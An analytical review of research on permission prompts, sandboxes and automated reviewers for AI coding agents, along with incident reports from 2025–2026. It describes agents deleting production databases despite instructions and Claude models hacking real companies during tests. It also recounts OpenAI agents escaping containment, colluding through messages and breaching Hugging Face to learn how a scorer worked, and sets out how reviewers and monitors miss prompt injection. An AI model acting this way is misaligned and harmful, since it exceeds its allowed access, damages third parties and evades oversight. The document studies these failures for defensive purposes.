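Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 before auto mode was released, covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

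Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

That may be partly right, but the reasons for interrupting do little to support it. In 32% of cases users wanted to supply missing context or correct something, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. Interruptions are therefore better evidence that people check the quality of the work than that they watch for harm. An interruption also comes too late if a harmful command finishes in a second.

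Experience may not have caused the rise in automatic approval either. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study appeared, a person had to run about five a day, and people who use an agent that heavily may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default and that some users may simply have been adjusting the product to suit them.

Other parts of the study suggest restraint. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers built on its models. It estimated that 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. These estimates are rough because Claude classified the actions, often with little information about the customer's wider system.

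Humans were involved in 67% of actions on complex work, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. This is worrying even if nobody chose it, because a long, complicated task probably gives an agent more chances to do damage.

### Who uses a sandbox

Sandboxes are another safeguard, alongside approval prompts. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people about sandboxes before building one for Macs. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, seven (10.3%) had stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

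The 35 who had never used a sandbox could give several reasons:

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People | Share of the 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 | 60.0% |
| Not aware of any good options | 11 | 31.4% |
| Security benefit not worth the effort | 9 | 25.7% |
| The agent's built-in sandbox is enough | 7 | 20.0% |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 | 11.4% |

Only the third reason is clearly the trade andybak described. The seven people who relied on a built-in sandbox may not belong in the table. If all seven had it switched on, the share of agent users with a sandbox rises from 38% to 49%.

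People who had tried a sandbox and given it up were much more likely to have made a deliberate trade. Six of the seven said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Including the nine in the table, 15 of the 68 agent users (22%) had considered a sandbox and decided against it.

Prasakis also asked the 33 current and former sandbox users what had caused them trouble. Eight had to set up their shell, tools and logins again, and eight struggled with ports and networking. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the rest of the machine. Fewer mentioned a difficult installation, confusion when managing several sandboxes, slowness, crashes, a mismatch between operating systems, or familiar tools that didn't work inside the sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

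These obstacles mostly concern setup and upkeep. Anthropic likewise wrote in March that its sandbox was safe but needed a lot of maintenance, while bypass mode needed none.

The survey is small and informal. Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich, and course forums and Slack channels at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, and he thinks real sandbox use is probably well below the survey's 38%. Even in a random sample, 26 of 68 people would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 50%. He also had a sandbox to build and wrote the answer options himself, which could have biased the results. The finding that many people had never thought about sandboxes is probably sound, since a sample with so many security specialists should understate it.

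### OpenClaw

OpenClaw supports andybak's point better than anything in Claude Code's records. It is an open-source agent that can work across a user's files, shell, email, calendar and online accounts. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026 and was the site's sixth most-starred project, five months after its first code appeared. The paper attributes this popularity to convenience and easy setup.

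Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills" other people have written. *After the Party* (2026) found that the public registry of skills nearly doubled between March and July 2026. Tens of thousands of skills contained signs of shell commands and network access, but few had much feedback from other users. Security scanners caught only 22% to 61% of the skills they should have flagged, so a careful user had no reliable way to check whether a skill was safe.

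A GitHub star doesn't show that anyone installed the software. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of them directly open to known attacks. OpenClaw's designers meant its gateway to accept connections only from the same machine. Some owners exposed it deliberately, but others misconfigured a container or ran it in the cloud without restricting access. The total doesn't separate these groups, so it doesn't show how many owners knowingly accepted the risk.

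*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) looked at what OpenClaw users wrote about their setups. Users decided what to give the agent access to when they installed it, not during a task. Some set tight limits. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, and another was afraid to connect it to company data. So even among people attracted to a very permissive agent, some gave up capability for safety.

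But someone who accepts the default at installation may never come back to the question.

### Attention and the design of the question

Permission prompts at least give users a chance to weigh safety against capability during the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to these prompts. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with three hours to deliver some work, he would read nothing.

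Most respondents still said they set limits on agents. About 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 22% refused to give blanket permission. Nearly 62% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data. Some of them may already have allowed this without noticing, given how much Codex can read by default.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline and that vendors shouldn't treat it as a preference. Their caution is reasonable, but their evidence is what volunteers said about themselves, and most people would rather say they were tired than admit to being reckless.

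Older research suggests that the design of a warning can matter as much as the person reading it. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which Salerno and colleagues cite, examined more than 25 million browser warnings. When the browser couldn't verify a website's identity, Chrome users continued anyway about 70% of the time, but Firefox users only about a third of the time. The two browsers may attract different people, but they also used warnings that looked and worked differently for the same kind of danger. Users of both browsers heeded most warnings about malware and phishing, so people don't ignore warnings in general. These results are consistent with Herley's point that people ignore warnings which rarely matter.

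Phone permissions are a less encouraging case. Early versions of Android listed everything an app could access and asked users to accept the whole list before installing the app. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Google later changed Android so that apps request sensitive permissions while running, and users can refuse one request and keep the app. The 2012 result shows that the older design worked badly, but not whether people read the newer requests.

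Many approval prompts from coding agents make it hard for users to judge what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. In that paper's 290 reports of problems with agents, user review failed in 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those 105, and the prompts didn't tell the user enough in 31, with some overlap.

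A better design can help even when people don't become more careful. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The ordinary "Always Allow" permitted everything the tool could do, while a redesigned prompt called ConLeash attached a specific boundary to it. Participants chose the option more often with ConLeash, but each click permitted less. The sample is tiny, but this result depends more on the button's design than on the particular participants.

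Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a larger experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The three groups worked under different systems:

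- One group had to approve or refuse every action.
- Another saw only the actions that a model had referred to them.
- The last group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who judged every action refused about 60% of the unrequested actions and approved 94% of those the task needed. They were far more discerning than one would expect from a 97% approval rate, but they saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had no deadline.

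The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only ten, so they rarely gave up control in advance when offered an explicit choice. But when the system asked them about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything, even though the descriptions were identical. Yan warns that these rates aren't fully comparable, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. Some approvals were also harmless. All 31 people who were asked whether the agent could phone the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and few real users would object to that.

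### Three explanations

**Users prefer capability.** The best evidence is that people start Claude Code in bypass mode even though the setting's name, which they have to type, contains the word "dangerously" and so gives them some warning. The six former sandbox users who found the benefit too small also made an informed choice, and the popularity of OpenClaw shows that many people want an agent with broad access.

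But users who turn on bypass mode don't always give up much safety. Someone who already approves every prompt without reading it lost almost all of the prompts' protection when they stopped reading, so switching the prompts off mainly saves them a lot of clicking. The figures on bypass mode would be strong evidence that users prefer capability to safety only if the prompts had been protecting them beforehand.

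**Users stop reading prompts.** The 97% approval rate is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Better evidence is that users refuse plans and prompts at different rates, and that a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents admitted to growing less careful. An Anthropic experiment provides stronger evidence still. Most of its 1,053 paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and their approval can't be explained by the request being routine. But fatigue doesn't explain why some people have never used a sandbox, since a sandbox doesn't require them to read anything.

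**One explanation is that users never face a clear choice between safety and capability.** The 60% who had never considered a sandbox and the 31% who knew of no good option support this, as do the Python rules, the raw commands in prompts and the OpenClaw gateways that owners exposed by mistake. It doesn't explain well why some people tried a sandbox and dropped it.

The explanations can all be true of one developer, who gets tired of prompts, has never heard of a convenient sandbox, and turns on bypass mode because it is the only way offered to stop them. This choice looks like a preference for capability, but the developer might have chosen differently with a better product.

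On this evidence, fatigue probably explains most of how people respond to prompts, and the lack of a clear choice explains much of the low use of sandboxes. Some users do deliberately prefer capability, but they seem to be a minority, perhaps the 22% in Prasakis's survey, which had an unusual sample. None of the data measures how much time safeguards took or how much risk users thought they were taking, the two quantities that determine whether users give up safety in the earlier cost model. If sandboxes were much more inconvenient, most users could come to prefer capability.

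### An experiment that could separate them

Yan's study is a useful model, but the simulated agent saved its participants no real work, so they had little reason to trade safety for capability. A better test would follow developers doing their own jobs for several weeks. Researchers would randomly assign them to different versions of the same coding agent and occasionally insert a request that looks dangerous but does nothing if approved.

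The explanations predict different results:

| Change to the agent | Users prefer capability | Users stop reading | Users never face a clear choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far fewer prompts, same wording | Little change in bad requests caught | Many more caught | Little change |
| Same number of prompts, with effects in plain language | Little change | Some gain at first, then a decline | Many more caught |
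| A ready-made sandbox offered next to bypass mode | Most choose bypass mode once the sandbox costs them noticeable time | Most keep whichever option the agent preselects | Most choose the sandbox and keep it |

To compare the explanations in the last row, the researchers would also vary which option the agent preselects and how much the sandbox slows the work. If most people leave the sandbox when it makes a task take 2% longer, andybak is close to right. If most people stay even when the task takes 20% longer, he is wrong about most users, at least while the sandbox lets them finish the job.

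The wording needs care too, because a plain-language prompt usually contains more information than a raw command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two approval screens that contained the same facts. One arranged them by time and the other by their combined consequences. Each of the 80 volunteers used only one of the study's four screens, so any difference between the groups using these two comes from the arrangement or from chance.

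The experiment would usually need only about 95 developers in each group to detect a difference between 40% and 60% choosing the sandbox. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more people, but the large vendors have enough users. A vendor that plans to change its default could delay the change for a random tenth of new users and compare the two groups. Once everyone has the new default, the vendor can't tell from its records which users want the setting and which never got around to changing it.

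## Whether an automatic reviewer can replace the user's approval

If most developers approve nearly every request, another model might judge the requests better. Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode on that idea, and OpenAI offers a competing feature for Codex called Auto-review. These reviewers don't get tired or face deadlines, but they are language models too and can misjudge what the user wanted.

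### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic described the process in March 2026:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. The user's own narrow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also pass without review, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control.
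3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the slower review also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user.

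An agent repairing auth.ts can read and edit the file without review, but the command that runs the tests goes to the fast filter. If the agent then tried to push the repair directly to the main branch, the reviewer would probably stop it, because a default rule forbids that.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and text planted in a file doesn't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. A separate check scans tool output for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

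Codex's Auto-review has a narrower role. According to OpenAI, the sandbox stays on and the reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, such as a blocked network request. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests that would have interrupted the user. Codex found a safer way in four of the seven cases it denied, so it stopped for the user only three times.

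Auto-review's approval rate of 99% is slightly higher than that of Claude Code's users, but neither rate is much evidence that the decisions were right. A better measure is the share of actions known to be dangerous that a reviewer catches. Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on real actions from its employees' Claude Code sessions. The full process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, which were dangerous things Claude had attempted.

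With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. At the measured rates, the reviewer blocks about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, and lets about two dangerous ones through. Although it rarely blocks a harmless action, about five in six of its blocks are mistakes because harmless actions are so much more common. These mistakes are less disruptive than they might be, since the agent can usually try another way.

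The fast filter alone would let through fewer than one of the ten dangerous actions, but it would block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the slower review lets through about one more dangerous action and blocks roughly 810 fewer harmless ones. This seems a sensible trade, because the filter alone would keep reaching the limit of 20 blocks and returning control to the user, which would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove.

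In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as approval for it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

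Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for work on servers and other infrastructure in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the scope or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still missed 70.3% of those that went too far, and it blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

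Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work they tested, which is fair because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. But developers often write vague requests, so someone who types "clean up the old stuff" should expect less protection than the 17% figure suggests. The results also weaken the case for letting all project edits through. Version control can restore a source file, but if that file controls a live system, restoring it may not undo what the agent's edit did to the system.

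### People against the reviewer

A miss rate of 17% may still be better than a person's. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study that compared the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command caused no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

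They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were a poor backup for it.

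Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue so far, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others.

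The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer would probably be more careful with a command aimed at their own database. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% is weaker evidence of how auto mode would handle new ones.

Even so, these objections would have to account for a very large gap. A person reviewing the same commands would need to catch more than 89% to beat auto mode, and even in the much easier conditions of Yan's experiment, people caught only about 60%. The study supports replacing the approvals of a developer who clicks through prompts, but it doesn't show that auto mode beats an attentive expert with only a few decisions to make. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

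Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

This comparison is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because they involve riskier work.

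### What the reviewer can't see

A reviewer may also miss a danger because the command looks harmless. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the project again. The agent runs `make clean && make`, a standard command for this. In one project, it deletes only the build folder, but in another, the project's own instructions for "clean" also delete the source code and its history. Auto mode is supposed to examine any code the agent wrote earlier in the session, but this code was there before the agent started.

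Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on two sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Harm with no approval | Harm with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 682 programming requests with various hidden dangers | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| 102 requests to run a tool that secretly damages a file | 71.6% | 62.7% |

The experiments used models from other companies as both the agent and the reviewer, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells. The agent without approval also ran in a different program from Claude Code, so the differences between the columns are imprecise. The high rate of harm in the bottom row is still a serious problem for any reviewer that judges only the text of a request and a command.

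Making such a reviewer stricter doesn't help much. Wu and colleagues paired each dangerous task in the bottom row with a harmless one that had the same request and command. When their own reviewer model was given the whole conversation but not what the command did, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records what changes. The reviewer then receives a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and restores the earlier state if it refuses. Replacing auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code with Caper cut harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the general tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden ones. Caper blocked only 2% of the harmless twins. In the researchers' own program, decisions typically took just over three seconds, about as long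 as without the report.

The result is promising, though Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the hidden tasks. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about Caper and writes code that behaves well during the trial run. Caper also can't undo a sent email or a payment, so it has to keep the network off or imitate the services a command tries to reach.

The usual permission prompt wouldn't help a person here either, because it shows only the command.

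### Deliberate attacks

The tests so far mostly involve mistakes, but Anthropic also paid outside specialists to attack auto mode. In a pilot described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions.

Apollo gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a repository is public. On the withheld attacks, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

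The results on the unseen attacks suggest a real improvement, because Anthropic couldn't tailor its changes to them. The 7% figure makes the reviewer look slightly better than it is, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had already studied. If the reviewer had started by missing 12% of the unseen attacks, the published changes would lower that to about 7.8%. All of these numbers come from Anthropic. Apollo Research published its methods and the questions the pilot raised, but no miss rates. One of its questions is how a reviewer can get informed consent from a user whose agent will work alone for days.

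Trajectory Labs, another firm that Anthropic hired, tested whether prompt injection could make the agent do something irreversible, such as send out private data. It wrote 72 scenarios containing planted text and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode.

With no successes in 720 runs, the attacks' true success rate is very probably below a limit somewhere between 0.4% and 4%. A rough upper limit for a result of zero is three divided by the number of independent trials, which gives about 0.4% for 720 trials. But the runs were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and an agent that recognizes a particular trick will probably recognize it every time. If the repeats added nothing, the test would amount to 72 trials and the limit would be about 4%. The repeats do add some information, because an attack that works one time in ten has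 a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

Even 720 independent trials couldn't rule out a risk that matters when attackers can keep trying. If one in 1,000 planted instructions worked, 720 trials would produce no successes 49% of the time. Both limits also hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older Claude model, while a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the current model.

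The test also provides very little evidence about the reviewer, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. When the same Claude models ran in bypass mode, which has no reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. That is about two successes if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

The results are more informative about OpenAI's Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. Anthropic published this comparison, which is unflattering to its competitor, and noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked some of the protections in both companies' products.

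Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the commands in the tester study. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the result on prompt injection. He gave the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a malicious program before running the tests. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this, because the command looks like ordinary setup.

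Later that month, an independent researcher reported an attack on auto mode that ran an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that the researcher tried each version only five times. The exact success rate is very uncertain with so few trials, but even a handful of successes shows that attacks were possible despite the earlier result of zero in 720. The Next Web reports that Anthropic told the researcher the product was working as designed.

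Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that testers misled the company's reviewer, Auto-review, into approving some commands. The researchers don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

### Longer runs with nobody watching

Auto mode's main benefit is that people can leave an agent to work unattended. Anthropic says that, among its business customers, developers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The developers who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, and the number of pull requests doesn't show how useful the changes were.

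Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting after it finished at 5 a.m.

More work creates more opportunities for harm, but 25% more work wouldn't cancel the reviewer's benefit. In the tester study, people let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 11%. With 25% more commands of every kind, auto mode would still let through about 84% fewer dangerous ones than people did. Users would have to run nearly eight times as many commands before auto mode let through as many dangerous ones as people did.

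Auto mode offers a smaller advantage to more careful users. Someone who catches 60% of dangerous actions lets through 40%, compared with the 17% that auto mode missed in March. If that user switched to auto mode, the risk would return to its original level once they ran about 2.4 times as many actions, which is easy to do with several agents working overnight.

These calculations count dangerous actions but don't measure the damage they cause. A deleted table is gone immediately, but some losses grow until somebody notices. If an agent starts fifty cloud servers at $2 an hour each, a developer loses $25 by noticing after 15 minutes and $700 by noticing after seven hours. An agent working alone may also build hours of work on an early mistake.

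The reviewer is also more likely to miss at least one dangerous action in a longer run. In the earlier example, about 1.7 dangerous actions get through in every 10,000 actions, so a run of 1,000 actions has about a 16% chance of at least one miss, and ten such runs have about an 82% chance. Someone who leaves an agent running every night should therefore expect the reviewer to fail eventually, and limit in advance what the agent can reach. Codex limits some of this access by default because Auto-review works on top of a sandbox. With auto mode, the user has to set up the sandbox separately.

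The customers in Vorwerck's account don't rely on the reviewer alone either. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Gusto has already limited what its agents can reach by the time auto mode makes any decision. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so its harshest critics are probably not among them.

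The Gusto engineer who approves production changes by hand is probably right to do so. He works in bursts of about twenty minutes on systems he knows, and he would be responsible for any mistake. Those are much better conditions for human review than the testers had. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

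## Whether containment held in the failures of 2025 and 2026

In most of the best-known failures of 2025 and 2026, the agent used access it already had, or a network connection that someone had left open by mistake or opened for a test. It did not have to break out of its containment. The main exception is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke through the boundary around them.

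Published incidents are a biased sample, because a deleted company database is more likely to be reported than a command that a sandbox blocked. The cases below show how containment fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

### Access the agent already had

In 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with Replit's coding agent when it wiped his production database, destroying more than 1,200 records. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and that Lemkin had told the agent 11 times not to change anything. The agent reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

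The agent was able to delete the data despite Lemkin's 11 instructions because its database credentials allowed it. An account without permission to delete tables would have prevented the loss even if he had given no instructions.

In April 2026 a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus deleted the production database of a start-up called PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that this took nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found a key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups too. Both accounts are second-hand, and some details are unreliable. Mallett wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic business, and press reports disagree about which cloud service was involved.

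If Smith is right about the key, limiting the agent to the project's files wouldn't have saved the database, because the key was among those files. Limiting the agent's network connections probably would have. A user watching the agent would have had nine seconds to step in.

@IT also summarizes cases that Docker collected. In December 2025, a developer asked Claude Code to tidy up packages in an old repository, and it deleted the developer's home directory. At Amazon, an engineer asked the company's Kiro agent to fix a minor bug in a tool that reports cloud costs. Kiro had an operator's permissions and deleted the production environment to rebuild it, which took the tool down in one Chinese region for 13 hours.

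Attackers have also exploited access that agents already had. In an attack on users of Nx, a popular programming tool, malicious code prompted AI agents on the victims' machines to look for GitHub tokens and SSH keys, which the attackers received. The attack did not depend on a sandbox failing, because the agents could read whatever their users could.

In November, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude of the University of Chicago had asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. An AI agent's role in another case is doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished Swedish television season that disappeared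 from a production server in October. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor".

Baude recovered his files from Dropbox. The television producers had to re-edit the season from raw footage because their backup had failed, and PocketOS reportedly lost its backups along with its database. A backup that the agent has no permission to delete limits the worst-case loss, even if nobody foresaw the mistake.

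### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in six runs. Each test asked Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target, and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the machines were online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that had built the tests. Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations:

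- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
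- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Two of the three organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

In September, Anthropic raised the count to four incidents in seven runs. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

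Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude seemed to believe the internet was part of the simulation. Researchers then reran the Mythos 5 test from various points with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection let the model reach those companies, but it doesn't explain why the model carried on despite signs that they were real.

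The researchers also found that auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of the three incidents they studied in depth. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer.

### The boundary that OpenAI's agents broke

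OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online, and also used it to message each other. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

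The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate for six days, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent organizations that study AI risk. OpenAI did not pay for their work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% took part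 in the exchange. But of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

Many agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but expected the automated scorer to reject those answers because of the method used. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's scorer didn't check the method, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

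Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at one week in July, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They say that any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the text.

Impossible tasks made the problem much worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. Ordinary coding agents also get impossible tasks when a file is missing or a login has expired. The agent in Anthropic's log that went looking for other people's tokens had just hit a login error.

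OpenAI also missed several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had administrator control of the package service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
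| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
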